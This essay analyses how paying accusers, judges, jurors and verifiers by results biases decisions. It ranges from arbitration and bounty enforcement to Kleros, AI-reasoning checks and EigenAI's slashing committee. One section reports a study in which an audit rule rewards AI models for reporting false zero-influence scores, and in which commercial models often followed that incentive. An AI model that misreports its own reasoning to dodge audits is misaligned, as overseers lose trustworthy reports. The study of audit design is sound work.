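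This effect can be strong. Suppose a list has ten arbitrators, five who lean towards firms and five who lean towards consumers. Each side strikes four, and one of the remaining two is picked at random. If both sides know the arbitrators, one of each kind remains and the chances are even. If only the firm knows them, it strikes four who lean towards consumers, and the consumer strikes four of the other six at random. The chance that the chosen arbitrator leans towards the firm is then five in six, even though no arbitrator has changed any decision.

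Arbitrators may also change their decisions once they notice who gets chosen. They are paid only for cases they are selected for, so those who want more work have a reason to become more acceptable to the side that selects carefully. In these disputes, that side is also the one accused of wrongdoing, so the bias is towards leniency, whereas it is towards harshness when police choose the judge.

Disclosure is a common safeguard. The ICC's 2026 rules require prospective arbitrators to disclose something if they have any doubt about whether they should, according to FGvW's *The new ICC Arbitration Rules 2026*. But an employee who learns that an arbitrator has heard four of the employer's cases may not know how those cases ended or whom to choose instead. Published records of each arbitrator's decisions would be more useful, although the employer's lawyers would probably still make better use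 of them than the employee would.

Assigning arbitrators at random from a fixed panel would help more, because neither side could then reward an arbitrator with another case. Arbitrators would still depend on whoever decides who stays on the panel. Private arbitration providers also need business. In 97% of the cases Colvin studied that ended in an award, the employer paid all the fees beyond a small filing fee. He warns that businesses may avoid providers that enforce fair procedures, which could lead providers to compete by weakening those procedures. He suggests that courts or regulators set common standards.

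## When accusers may be paid by results and judges may not

There is a serious case for paying the people who find offenders and bring them before an adjudicator by results. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) proposed that private firms investigate crimes and catch and prosecute offenders. A firm that won would keep the whole fine, and a firm that lost would repay the defendant's legal costs. A court would still decide each case, so the firms would act only as accusers.

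### Why an enforcer who keeps the fine is hard to bribe

The main argument for the proposal concerns bribery. Garoupa and Klerman's *Corruption and Private Law Enforcement* traces the problem to the gap between the fine and the enforcer's reward. Suppose an offender faces a fine of $10,000. An enforcer on a salary gains nothing by prosecuting, so a dishonest one might drop the case for $500. An enforcer who keeps half the fine would want at least $5,000, but any bribe between $5,000 and $10,000 still leaves both of them better off. If the enforcer keeps the whole fine, no bribe can leave both better off.

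English history fits this reasoning fairly well. For much of the early modern period, private informers prosecuted minor offences and often received half the fine. The law forbade them to settle privately with offenders, but the authorities rarely enforced the ban. Elizabeth I and James I sometimes gave one person the sole right to prosecute an offence, and these monopolists became notorious for blackmail. Competition between informers helped, because an offender who paid off one might still be prosecuted by another.

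A reward larger than the penalty causes a different problem. A law of 1744 gave ten shillings to anyone who turned in a beggar. The beggar then spent a few days in a house of correction. Many beggars thought a few shillings worth the stay, so informers paid them a share of the reward to beg and be turned in.

Keeping the fine also makes enforcers work harder. Baumann, Bienenstock and colleagues (2022) tested this with a laboratory game in *Fines as enforcers’ rewards or as a transfer to society at large?* An enforcer could spend 50 points for a 50% chance of catching a player who took points from someone else, and the fine was 250 points. More enforcers spent the points when they would receive the fine than when a charity would. The increase was largest among people with low scores on a morality questionnaire, so such a reward may attract less scrupulous people to enforcement.

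The game made it impossible to punish an innocent player. Baumann and colleagues contrast it with a 2013 experiment by Xiao, in which enforcers could profit by punishing honest players as well as dishonest ones. In that experiment, punishment lost much of its influence on how people behaved.

### Too much enforcement or too little

Landes and Posner (1974) argue in *The Private Enforcement of Law* that enforcers who keep the fine may work too hard. If an offence does $100 of harm and the government catches every offender, a fine of $100 is enough. But catching everyone is expensive, so the government could catch one offender in 100 and fine that person $10,000. The expected fine would still be $100, and enforcement would cost much less.

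If private enforcers collect $10,000 for a conviction that costs them $500, they make a large profit, so more firms enter and all of them search harder until the profit is gone. Many more than one offender in 100 then pays $10,000, and enforcement increases even though the government set the fine high to save on it. A monopoly would search less, because each extra conviction deters people who would have paid fines later, but Landes and Posner thought it would still search too much.

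Polinsky (1979), in *Private versus Public Enforcement of Fines*, showed that private enforcers may also do too little. They have to cover their costs from fines, and people who obey the law don't pay any. A government, unlike a private firm, can run its police at a loss if the harm they prevent is large enough.

Polinsky's worked example can be restated in dollars. Everyone has $10,000, so that is the largest possible fine, and people's gains from offending are spread evenly between nothing and $10,000. Catching all offenders costs $2,500 per member of the population, and catching a smaller fraction costs proportionately less. With a fine of $10,000 and a 75% chance of paying it, the expected fine is $7,500, so only the quarter of people who would gain more than that offend. Fines bring in $1,875 per member of the population, which exactly covers the cost of enforcement. Competing firms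 stop there because catching a larger fraction would lose them money.

| Harm from each offence | Best fraction to catch | Fraction competing firms catch | Fraction a monopoly catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7,500 | 50% | 75% | 37.5% |
| $10,000 | 75% | 75% | 37.5% |
| $11,500 | 90% | 75% | 37.5% |

Competing firms enforce too much in the first row, as Landes and Posner predicted, and too little in the last. The monopoly enforces too little in all three rows.

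The government can correct how many offenders competing firms catch by paying the firms more or less than the fine. In this example, a reward of $5,000 per conviction would lower the fraction caught to 50%, and a reward of $25,000 would raise it to 90%. But with the smaller reward, an offender and a firm would both gain from a bribe of between $5,000 and $10,000. The larger reward is two and a half times the fine, so firms could profit by inventing offences or by paying people to commit them, as informers did under the 1744 law.

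However large the reward per conviction, the monopoly would not catch more than half the offenders, because catching a larger share would deter so many people that it would have fewer left to catch. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* strengthens this argument with a later model of a single enforcer paid for each detection.

### Why the argument doesn't extend to judges

The calculations so far assume that enforcers convict only guilty people. Landes and Posner later drop that assumption and list four ways an enforcer could increase its income. It could invent an offence, frame an innocent person for a real one, or encourage someone to commit a crime. It could also let a crime go ahead instead of stopping the attempt, because the penalty for the completed crime is heavier.

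They doubted that these abuses would be common. They argued that framing someone is usually a poor investment, because money spent on proving the truth tends to achieve more than money spent on proving a falsehood. They added that entrapment is a defense, that an enforcer who waits for a graver crime may lose the case to a competitor, and that public police commit the same abuses. But the replies about framing and entrapment depend on a court that earns nothing by convicting. If the judge takes a share of the fine, framing someone becomes a much better investment.

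An offender can bribe a salaried judge, whereas a judge who kept the whole $10,000 fine would have no reason to accept less from a guilty person. But that judge would also earn $10,000 by convicting an innocent person, who might pay nearly that much for an acquittal. An accuser can make a similar threat, but the accused can refuse to pay and go to court. If the court wrongly convicts 5% of the innocent people who come before it, an innocent person might pay the accuser about $500 to avoid the risk of the fine, plus something to avoid the cost and worry of a trial.

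Exaggerated severity works the same way. An accuser who describes a $10,000 offence as a $14,000 one still has to persuade the adjudicator, who may cut the penalty, as the administrative law judge did in *Marshall v. Jerrico*. When an adjudicator exaggerates, the accused can only appeal, which costs money and may not be worth doing to save $4,000.

Hanson's *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, a recent proposal to privatize most of criminal justice, would offer large cash bounties to competing enforcers, who could also earn them by exposing one another's crimes. Even this proposal makes an exception for court judges.

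### A biased investigator and a biased decision-maker

*Whose Bias?* makes the same distinction in a model where the bias is a mistaken belief about guilt. An investigator wants a conviction, spends resources gathering evidence and must disclose everything she finds. A decision-maker convicts if the evidence makes guilt probable enough. One of them initially overestimates the chance that the defendant is guilty, and both know they disagree.

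The next table applies the model's formulas to an illustrative case. The true chance of guilt is 30%, and the decision-maker convicts when the estimated chance reaches 60%. Given what evidence costs, the investigator gives up once her estimate falls 45 percentage points below the estimate she needs. The biased party starts with an estimate of 40% instead of 30%.

| Who overestimates guilt | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants convicted |
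|---|---|---|
| Neither | 19% | 67% |
| The investigator | 17% | 58% |
| The decision-maker | 42% | 94% |

An innocent defendant is slightly safer with the biased investigator. The investigator knows that the decision-maker is more doubtful than she is, so she needs enough evidence to raise her own estimate of the chance of guilt to 70%, and she gives up when it falls to 25%. At that point, an unbiased investigator with the same evidence would put the chance at about 18% and would keep looking until it fell to 15%. Because the biased investigator stops sooner, she misses some evidence that would have convicted innocent people and some that would have convicted guilty ones.

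A biased decision-maker always hurts an innocent defendant, and in the example convicts on evidence that makes guilt only 49% likely. A biased investigator is beneficial only if the bias is slight, the standard for conviction is fairly low and the reward is large relative to the cost of evidence. If the standard is very high and the investigator is close to dropping the case, a small bias on her part can hurt an innocent defendant more than the same bias in the decision-maker.

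Paying an accuser more for convictions can still hurt innocent people. When the investigator in *Whose Bias?* has no mistaken belief but gains more from a conviction, the larger payoff always leaves an innocent defendant worse off. In the paper's example, with neither party overestimating guilt, raising that payoff by half increases wrongful convictions from 19% to 26%. The model also requires the investigator to disclose evidence that helps the defendant, but a bounty hunter may be able to hide such evidence.

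### Whistleblowers and suits on the government's behalf

The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays people who report violations of securities law between 10% and 30% of what it collects if their original information leads to penalties and repayments of more than $1 million. These whistleblowers can earn more from a larger penalty, but they don't decide whether there was a violation or how serious it was.

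The SEC chooses the percentage and can lower it if the whistleblower delayed unreasonably. That gives people less reason to wait while a fraud grows, which was one of Landes and Posner's worries. The scheme does less to discourage worthless tips. By the SEC's count, two people sent more than 14,000 of the roughly 25,000 whistleblower tips it received in fiscal year 2024, and they are unlikely to have investigated each one carefully.

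The False Claims Act, which dates from 1863, goes further and lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the federal government. The person who sues usually receives 15% to 25% of the money recovered if the government takes over the case, and 25% to 30% if it doesn't. A company that loses owes three times the government's losses, so a $1 million fraud can lead to a $3 million judgment, before any further penalties, and a reward of $450,000 to $900,000.

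An employee who waits for a $1 million fraud to reach $2 million could double that reward. But only the first person to sue can collect, so waiting is risky. A court can also reduce the share of someone who planned the fraud, which discourages people from reporting their own. If the government stays out of the case and the claim is clearly frivolous, the court can make the person who sued pay the defendant's legal fees. Becker and Stigler proposed a stricter rule, under which every losing enforcer would pay.

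The Justice Department has historically joined only a minority of these suits. The others aren't necessarily baseless, since the department may decline a sound case for lack of staff. The more serious weakness is that a defendant may settle a doubtful claim before any court examines it. A company that would spend $400,000 fighting a suit, with a 10% chance of losing $3 million, would save money on average by settling for anything under $700,000.

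### Bug bounties

A bug bounty is a reward for reporting a security flaw in software, and it is usually larger for a more serious flaw. The person who reports the flaw is the accuser, and the software's developers judge whether it is real and how serious it is. The developers or their sponsors often pay the reward, which gives them a financial reason to call a flaw minor. The accuser has a financial reason to call it serious, and the Linux news site LWN quotes a complaint that "every report is labeled critical".

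The developers of curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, stopped paying bounties for reports of flaws at the end of January 2026. According to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, false reports, many of them written by AI, had overwhelmed the small team.

The team had tried other remedies first. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, added a form that asked reporters whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He also banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. LWN reports that public shaming worked to some degree but didn't stop the flood of reports.

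AI was also useful to honest reporters. Stenberg knew of more than 100 good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. But AI also let people produce bad reports with almost no effort. If a made-up report has a 1% chance of earning $1,000, it is worth $10 on average. That is too little for an afternoon's work but enough for a minute's. The developers may still need an afternoon to show that the report is wrong.

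Curl's developers had no reason to accept false reports, and the flood of them didn't depend on the developers accepting many. It did harm mainly by taking up time they could have spent on real flaws.

### When a reward for accusers is tolerable

A reward that rises with the penalty is tolerable if someone independent decides the case, the accuser loses something by making a baseless accusation, and the reward has a cap. Independence is not enough by itself, because a large increase in accusations against innocent people can lead even an unbiased adjudicator to wrong decisions. In the earlier example of 100 accused people, there was strong evidence against 12 guilty people and four innocent ones. If a new reward leads accusers to bring in another 320 innocent people, and the evidence against them is strong as often as it was against the original innocent people, there will be strong evidence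 against 12 guilty people and 20 innocent ones. An adjudicator who doesn't notice the change will fine 16 more innocent people, and one who does notice should acquit everybody, including the guilty.

A deposit that accusers lose if their accusation is rejected can prevent this. The table shows an accuser's average profit from accusing an innocent person when the reward is 10% of the penalty. A careful adjudicator wrongly upholds 5% of these accusations, and a careless one upholds 95%.

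| Penalty and terms | Profit with a careful adjudicator | Profit with a careless adjudicator |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000, no deposit | $50 | $950 |
| $10,000, $100 deposit | −$45 | $945 |
| $1 million, $100 deposit | $4,905 | $94,995 |
| $1 million, $100 deposit, reward capped at $1,500 | −$20 | $1,420 |

If the adjudicator is careful, the deposit makes baseless accusations unprofitable when the penalty is small, and the cap does so when the penalty is large. A larger deposit could replace the cap, but it would also keep out honest accusers who can't afford it. The cap may deter honest accusers too, since an employee who risks a career to expose a $1 million fraud may want more than $1,500. The False Claims Act and the SEC's scheme allow larger rewards for that reason, so they depend more on careful investigation.

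Neither safeguard works if the adjudicator is careless. The accuser almost never loses the deposit, and the cap limits the profit on each accusation but not the number of accusations. An accuser whose claims nearly always succeed without scrutiny in effect decides both fault and severity, so rewarding it is like paying an adjudicator a share of the penalty. The same is true of a challenger who receives part of a slashed deposit, or a critic whose reports an AI judge accepts unread.

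This can happen even where the law provides a proper hearing, as with uncontested camera tickets and the employers in *Marshall* who missed the deadline to object. Some accusations also do harm before any hearing. When police in Birmingham, Alabama, earned a bounty for each arrest, they arrested many Black workers for offences such as gambling, according to a Cato Institute book review. Workers left for places where the police were less likely to harass them, and local businesses eventually pressed successfully to end the bounty.

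Careful accusers win most of their cases, so a high success rate doesn't by itself mean that nobody is checking the accusations. A safer rule is to pay the reward only after an independent adjudicator has examined the evidence, even if the accused has paid or failed to respond. For minor penalties, checking every uncontested case would be expensive, and it may be simpler to pay the accuser a fixed fee.

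## Pay for accuracy and test for bias

Rewards for accusers are safe only if the adjudicator examines the evidence, and a flat fee gives the adjudicator no financial reason to do so. In the example of 100 accused people, an adjudicator who acquits everyone without reading the evidence is right 80 times. One who reads it and convicts only when it is strong is right 88 times, but earns the same flat fee for far more work.

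### A deduction for mistakes of either kind

One remedy is to keep the flat fee and subtract a fixed amount, d, whenever a review finds that the adjudicator got a case wrong. Each case has probability m of being randomly selected for review. The deduction is the same for convicting an innocent person as for acquitting a guilty one, and the same for a $1,000 penalty as for a $1 million one. The adjudicator therefore gains nothing by choosing a larger penalty.

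Reading the evidence raises the chance of being right by eight percentage points, so it saves the adjudicator an average of 0.08 × m × d per case. If the reading takes $40 worth of time, it is worthwhile to the adjudicator only when m × d is at least $500. If the chance of review, m, is 25%, d must be at least $2,000.

The deduction is unnecessary for an adjudicator who puts the personal cost of a mistake at $1,000, as in the earlier calculations, because avoiding eight mistakes in 100 cases is already worth $80 per case to them. It is meant for people who don't much mind being wrong, such as anonymous online jurors.

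In the example, even careful adjudicators get 12 cases out of 100 wrong. They lose an average of $60 per case as a result, so the fee has to rise from $128 to $188 to leave them no worse off. A bonus of $2,000 for every reviewed case they decided correctly would give the same incentive but cost an average of $440 per case.

The deduction is more than ten times the fee, so it works only if the adjudicator posts a deposit or has a year's fees to lose. If they could lose only the $188 fee for that case, reading would save them about $15 even if someone reviewed every case. The reviewer should not receive the deducted money, because they would then profit from the adjudicator's mistakes.

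Reviewers also make mistakes, and if a review gives the wrong answer 10% of the time in either direction, the deduction d has to rise to $2,500. A reviewer who sees only the original file and follows the same standard will always agree with a careful adjudicator, including about the four innocent people who have strong evidence against them. With such a reviewer, a deduction of $1,000 is enough, but it rewards the adjudicator for matching the reviewer's judgments, including prejudiced ones. A review is more useful when it brings new evidence, such as a laboratory test.

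Accuracy pay can offset a small penalty share, but it is a poor substitute for removing the share. Suppose an adjudicator keeps 8% of each penalty and puts the cost of a mistake at $1,000. With a penalty of $10,000, the deduction for mistakes raises their evidence threshold from 0.1 to 0.23, enough to stop them convicting on mixed evidence. With a penalty of $100,000, their share is worth $8,000 and they will still convict everyone.

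### When only convictions reach review

Appeals reduce the work of review because the accused looks for the mistakes, but people who have been acquitted don't appeal. If only appeals can lead to a deduction, an adjudicator who cares only about pay can avoid every deduction by acquitting everyone, without reading any of the cases.

A more conscientious adjudicator will also lean towards acquittal. Suppose they put the cost of either mistake at $1,000, and a quarter of wrongful convictions lead to a successful appeal and a $2,000 deduction. Their threshold for convicting rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If every wrongful conviction leads to a successful appeal, the threshold is 0.75, which equals the probability of guilt when the evidence is strong. With a slightly larger deduction, they would acquit all 100 people.

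Reviewing only acquittals, perhaps because accusers can complain and the accused can't, creates the opposite bias. The solution is to sample convictions and acquittals for review at the same rate. Reviewing an acquittal need not expose anyone to a second trial, because the result can affect the adjudicator's pay without changing the verdict.

### When the decision affects the chance of review

Reviewers with little time tend to check the decisions that seem most important first, so an adjudicator can influence whether anyone checks their work. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in AI models that explain their own answers. A model answers a question and then scores each part of the input, such as a number in a math problem, from 0 to 1 for how much it influenced the answer. To check a score, the researchers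 replace that part three times and measure how often the answer changes. The model's penalty is the squared difference between its score and that frequency.

Three replacements give only a rough measurement. If a part of the input changes the answer half the time, an honest score of 0.5 still loses about 0.08 on average when someone checks it. If the chance of a check is fixed, the model can't avoid that loss by misreporting, so it does best by giving an honest score. But if the researchers concentrate their checks on the parts with high scores, the model can avoid both the check and the loss by giving a score of zero.

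Zhang and colleagues calculated that an agent maximizing its expected payoff under this rule would report 36.9% of the factors as having no influence. A bonus for each reported factor that the researchers checked had the opposite effect, leading the agent to claim influence for factors that had none. When the researchers reserved 10% of the checks for factors chosen regardless of the report, about 98% of the reports were truthful.

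The experiment also included five commercial language models. They nearly always followed the incentive when given a table of the payoff from each possible report, but did so much less when given only a description of the audit rule. The experiment therefore shows more about which audit rules reward dishonesty than about how often current models find the dishonest strategy by themselves.

Adjudicators face a similar choice when they set severity. Suppose a second rater reviews only penalties above $10,000, and the adjudicator loses $10 times the square of the difference between the two ratings, measured in thousands of dollars. If honest raters typically differ by $3,000, a review costs even an honest adjudicator about $90. An adjudicator who thinks $11,000 is right can avoid the review by declaring $10,000. If passing a review earned a bonus instead, the adjudicator would have a reason to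 declare penalties just above $10,000.

Selecting reviews by what people report can work if the checks are accurate enough. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, consider students who report their own scores on a home exam and a teacher who can retest a few of them. In one version of their scheme, any student can take a grade of 50% without a retest. A student who claims 80% faces a 37.5% chance of a retest and gets zero if the claim was false. A liar who claims 80% averages 50%, no better than claiming nothing. If the teacher could give liars minus 100% instead of zero, a one-in-six chance of a retest would be enough.

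An honest student loses nothing in this scheme because the retest is perfect, but an honest adjudicator loses from an imperfect review and so has a reason to avoid one. It is therefore safer to select cases for review at random or by facts the adjudicator doesn't control, such as the penalty the accuser asked for.

### Pay for agreeing with the majority

A review needs someone who can find out the truth at a reasonable cost. When nobody can, some systems pay adjudicators for agreeing with one another.

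The best-known example is Kleros, which settles disputes on the Ethereum blockchain. *Accord* (2026), which proposes a similar system on another blockchain, summarizes how it works. Kleros draws jurors at random from people who have deposited tokens, with probability proportional to their deposits. The jurors vote in secret and then reveal their votes. The answer with the most votes wins, and the jurors who chose it share the fee and the deposits that the other jurors lose.

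The theory comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that people who can't communicate may still coordinate on an answer that stands out. In Kleros, the truth is supposed to stand out because each juror expects the others to vote for it. But this gives jurors a reason to think about what the others will do, as Oxford Law Blogs (2026) points out, and that isn't always the same as thinking about the evidence.

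Suppose three jurors each deposit $50 and share a $60 fee. If they all agree, each earns $20. If they split two to one, each juror in the majority earns $55 ($30 from the fee and $25 from the lost deposit), and the third loses $50. None of these amounts depends on which side wins or on the size of the penalty, so this scheme avoids the bias created by paying jurors a share of the penalty.

It is less effective against laziness. In a reply to critics in Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Kleros*, Kleros argued that a juror who votes without careful thought will probably lose money on average. That is true of a juror who votes at random. If the other two jurors always reach the same careful verdict, the random voter earns $20 half the time and loses $50 the other half.

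A juror who always acquits does better. In the 100 cases, careful jurors would acquit 84 people, so this juror would earn $20 in 84 cases and lose the $50 deposit in the other 16, for an average profit of $8.80 per case. The deposit would have to exceed $105 for this juror to lose money on average.

Kleros' *Uncommon answers* considers setting a different fee and deposit for each possible answer, which could make it less profitable to vote for the usual answer every time. But when the uncommon answer is that someone is at fault, a larger fee for that answer is a conviction fee, because three jurors who all found fault would earn more than three who all acquitted.

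*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that applies majority pay to the checking of AI reasoning. The system divides a model's reasoning into small steps and assigns each step to programs, AI models or human experts, who vote on whether it is sound. A human expert's vote counts as correct if it agrees with the consensus. In the paper's numerical example, a correct vote earns 6 units, and an incorrect one loses 8 units with a probability of 20% to 50%, depending on the voter's record.

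They assume that an honest expert is wrong 30% of the time. Even at the highest chance of losing the 8 units, that expert earns an average of 3 units per step. But a lazy expert who approves every step without reading it agrees with the consensus whenever the consensus approves. If the consensus approves 90% of steps, the lazy expert earns an average of 5 units per step under the same formula. The lazy expert earns more than the honest one, and builds a better record, whenever the consensus approves more than 70% of steps.

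TRUST requires each voter to submit a sealed vote before seeing any others. This stops voters from copying one another, but a voter who knows that most steps pass can still guess the likely result.

### What the theory says about majority pay

*Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (Caragiannis and Schwartzbach, 2022) models jurors who don't care who wins and choose how much effort to make. More effort makes well-informed jurors more likely to reach the right answer and misinformed jurors less likely to. The jurors can't tell which kind they are, but they can compare their opinions on past cases with how the votes went.

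The paper proves two discouraging results for any payment that depends only on how many jurors voted the same way. First, making no effort is always an equilibrium, meaning no juror can do better by changing strategy alone. If everyone else votes at random, studying the case doesn't help a juror predict the majority. Second, every equilibrium that usually produces the right verdict has a mirror image that produces the wrong one just as often. Jurors who all vote against their own opinions agree as much as jurors who all vote with them, so they earn the same.

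Caragiannis and Schwartzbach then simulated 100 jurors over 50 rounds to see which equilibrium they would reach. When the reward for joining the majority was small, the verdicts were mostly random. When the reward was above a certain level, verdicts became reliably right if well-informed jurors clearly outnumbered misinformed ones, and reliably wrong if misinformed jurors clearly outnumbered well-informed ones. The jurors also had to start by making a real effort. This supports paying jurors for joining the majority if they already tend to be right, but larger rewards can't create that tendency.

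The system may also be expensive. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Andrew Hall calculate the cheapest way to pay for informed votes in *The problem with slashing or majority rewards*, published in 2023 by a16z crypto, a venture capital firm's blockchain arm. A voter can learn the right answer at a cost, or guess. If one of the two answers is right with probability q, a voter who guesses it collects the reward with probability q. Learning is worthwhile only if the reward is at least the cost of learning divided by 1 − q.

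In the paper's example, a project wants three votes, at least two of them informed, and q is 60%. The voters' costs total $23, but the project has to pay them $71.50. Guessing accounts for only part of the difference. Even if the project could see who had studied the question, it would still have to pay $58 under the paper's formulas, because it has to pay people enough to reveal their true costs. Guessing becomes much more expensive as the answer becomes more predictable. If q were 90%, the project would have to pay $319.

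This is a serious problem for adjudication, where one verdict is often far more common. In the 100 cases, where careful jurors acquit 84% of the time and reading costs $40, each juror would need a reward of $250 per case to make reading worthwhile. A $40 fee with a $210 deposit at risk gives the same incentive for less money. But that holds only if careful jurors always agree. If they sometimes disagree in good faith, some will lose their deposits, and the fee has to rise to compensate them.

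### How a shared bias earns money

Majority pay penalizes jurors whose bias is unusual and rewards those whose bias is common. Suppose one of the three jurors who each risk $50 has read the evidence and thinks the accused is innocent, but knows that many people distrust this kind of defendant. The juror estimates a 70% chance that each of the other two will vote to convict. That juror would earn an average of $28.40 by voting to convict and $0.40 by voting to acquit.

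The other jurors may be reasoning in the same way. All three could privately favor acquittal and still convict, and the unanimous vote would look like strong evidence that they were right. The payment wouldn't correct them over time either, since each would have earned $20.

Kleros lets the losing side appeal to a larger jury, and each appeal doubles the jury and adds one more juror. This makes it much more expensive to bribe a majority, but it doesn't help against a bias that most potential jurors share. Suppose each juror independently has a 60% chance of getting a certain kind of case wrong. The majority will be wrong about 65% of the time with three jurors, 71% with seven, and 79% with 15.

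A large voter can have a similar effect. According to *Accord*, someone with about 25% of the voting power in UMA, where token holders vote to settle disputes, changed the outcome of a $7 million prediction market in March 2025. UMA weights votes by tokens and doesn't draw a jury, so the case is weak evidence about Kleros. But wherever pay depends on being in the majority, anyone who expects a large holder to win has a reason to vote the same way.

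It is hard to say how often this happens in practice. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) pointed out that nobody had yet measured Kleros's error rate, so the claim that its jurors converged on the truth was a conjecture. Agreement between jurors can't show that they are right, because jurors with a shared bias also agree.

### Tests for an adjudicator in service

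The most direct test is a planted case, which has a known answer and which the adjudicator decides without knowing it is a test. This is easier with automated verifiers than with courts, because an operator can simply submit a job it knows to be sound, whereas testing a court would mean holding a trial for a fictitious defendant.

The planted cases need to be difficult. In the 100-case example, an 8% penalty share changes verdicts only when the evidence is mixed, so a test using only innocent people with weak evidence against them would find no bias. The adjudicator also has to believe that the penalty is real, because otherwise the share gives no incentive to convict.

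Accuracy pay can also use planted cases instead of reviews, with a deduction for each wrong answer. If 5% of cases are planted, with the same mix of guilt and evidence as real ones, the deduction has to be $10,000 to make reading worthwhile. If half of the planted cases are guilty ones instead, always acquitting is wrong more often, so a deduction of about $2,900 is enough. But adjudicators who discover this mix will be harsher when the evidence is mixed, because such evidence implies a 36% chance of guilt in a planted case and only 12.5% in a real one.

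Severity usually has no known answer, so the best test is a blind re-rating. Someone on a flat fee reads the same file and gives a dollar figure for how serious the fault was, without seeing the original figure, which would probably influence theirs. If the differences between the two figures have a standard deviation of $6,000, about 70 cases are enough to detect that the original figures are $2,000 higher on average. A gap doesn't prove that pay caused it, since the adjudicator may have heard witnesses whom the second rater didn't. Re-rating the decisions of adjudicators on a flat fee as well would show how large the gap is when pay can't explain it.

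If cases are assigned at random, each adjudicator should receive about the same proportion of guilty people. A large difference in how often they find fault must then come from the adjudicators, though it may reflect temperament rather than pay, as it might have with Ciavarella in Pennsylvania. To isolate the effect of pay, adjudicators should also be randomly assigned either a share of penalties or a flat fee. The comparison can show that one group is harsher, but not which group is right. Planted cases can help to show that.

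If nobody is willing to assign pay at random, the next best option is to compare rulings before and after pay changes. Other changes can make the effect of pay hard to isolate, as they did for the English judges who lost their fees in 1799, so it helps to include a similar court whose pay stayed the same. If findings of fault fall from 48% to 30% where pay changed, and from 48% to 44% where it didn't, the change in pay probably accounts for about 14 of the 18 points.

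### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a tester wants to know whether adjudicators with a penalty share make more false findings than adjudicators on a flat fee. Let the two groups' false-finding rates be p₁ and p₂. The number of innocent cases that each group has to decide is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The figure 7.85 comes from two common choices, 5% significance and 80% power. At 5% significance, the test will find a difference 5% of the time when there is none. At 80% power, it will detect a real difference of the stated size 80% of the time.

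For rates of 5% and 10%, the term in square brackets is 0.0475 + 0.09, or 0.1375, and the squared difference is 0.0025, which gives about 430 innocent cases per group. The table gives the number for other rates.

| Flat-fee group | Penalty-share group | Innocent cases per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | About 20 |
| 5% | 20% | About 75 |
| 5% | 10% | About 430 |
| 5% | 6% | About 8,200 |

The first row matches the effect of an 8% share in the 100 cases, so a bias that large would be easy to detect. But with only 50 innocent cases per group, the test would miss a smaller bias, such as a rise from 5% to 10%, about five times in six, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be weak evidence that there is no bias.

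These figures count only innocent people. A tester who plants cases can make the accused innocent in all of them, although adjudicators may notice if none is guilty. With real cases, if 80% of the accused are innocent, each group needs about 540 cases, and someone has to establish the truth in each.

The formula also treats every decision as independent, but decisions by the same adjudicator tend to resemble one another. If ten adjudicators decide 43 cases each, and differences between adjudicators account for 5% of the variation in their decisions, the 430 decisions contain only about as much information as 140 independent ones. Adding adjudicators helps more than giving each one more cases.

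An automated verifier may be able to decide 430 planted cases in an afternoon, but a village court like Mayor Pugh's would take years to hear that many. For a court of that size, removing the penalty share makes more sense than waiting for proof that it does harm.

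## Pay verifiers who decide whether an AI agent loses its deposit

In EigenAI, a service for running AI models, verifiers earn part of an operator's deposit when the operator loses a challenge. Alves and colleagues argue that this can't lead to false findings, because the verifiers check only whether a computer gives the same answer twice. That argument is fairly strong for repeatable calculations, but it depends on a voting rule with a serious flaw, and it doesn't apply to verifiers who judge whether an agent did good work.

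### How an operator loses its deposit

An operator signs a receipt that identifies the model, the request and the answer. The answer then stays provisional for a fixed period, during which anyone can ask for a light audit or file a full challenge. In a light audit, a few randomly chosen verifiers rerun the request, but only a full challenge can cost the operator its deposit.

After a full challenge, the system draws the committee of verifiers, weighting each verifier's chance of selection by its deposit. Each selected verifier reruns the request in an enclave, a sealed part of a computer. The enclave can prove which software it is running, so it can receive the key to the encrypted record.

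Suppose the deposit is $10,000 and the committee's 30 members share 10% of anything slashed. Each earns about $33 if the operator loses and nothing if the operator wins. The paper doesn't say whether members who voted for the operator would also get a share. It does mention that usage fees may fund small bounties for light audits and that users may one day be able to buy extra audits, but neither source pays a verifier who upholds the operator in a full challenge.

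This is still largely a design. According to EigenCloud's documentation for the service, Eigen Labs itself operates it, so there isn't yet an open market of operators for verifiers to police.

### Eleven votes out of thirty

Under the rule that Alves and colleagues describe, the operator's answer stands if at least two thirds of the committee vote that it matches. Otherwise the system slashes the deposit. On a committee of 30, the operator needs 20 votes, so 11 verifiers can cause a slash that the other 19 oppose.

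The system then adopts the committee's majority answer as correct. In this example, 19 verifiers reproduced the operator's answer, so the system would take the operator's deposit and then accept the operator's answer. This is probably a drafting mistake. Elsewhere the paper says that a result needs two-thirds agreement and that a mismatch triggers slashing. Those statements would also fit a rule that slashes only when two thirds of the committee find a mismatch.

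The rule also counts a missing vote as a vote against the operator, because it divides by the size of the whole committee. According to the paper, the honest majority can still reach a verdict when some verifiers are offline. But if 11 of the 30 are offline, the verdict is always to slash.

The 11 verifiers don't need to conspire. The paper describes no penalty for a verifier who wrongly reports a mismatch, unless the whole network intervenes. A lazy verifier could report a mismatch every time without rerunning anything, and collect $33 whenever enough others also reported one. Verifiers who do conspire could also file the challenge through a friend. If the challenger's fraction is 50%, the group would take $5,000 on top of its verifiers' pay.

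It would be safer to slash only when two thirds of the committee find a mismatch, and to draw a new committee when neither side reaches two thirds. A third of the committee could then delay a justified slash but couldn't cause an unjustified one.

### What protects an honest operator

Alves and colleagues' main defence is that honest reruns always produce the same bytes. A verifier whose answer matches the operator's would have to lie to report a mismatch, and the client could expose the lie by rerunning the request with the published settings.

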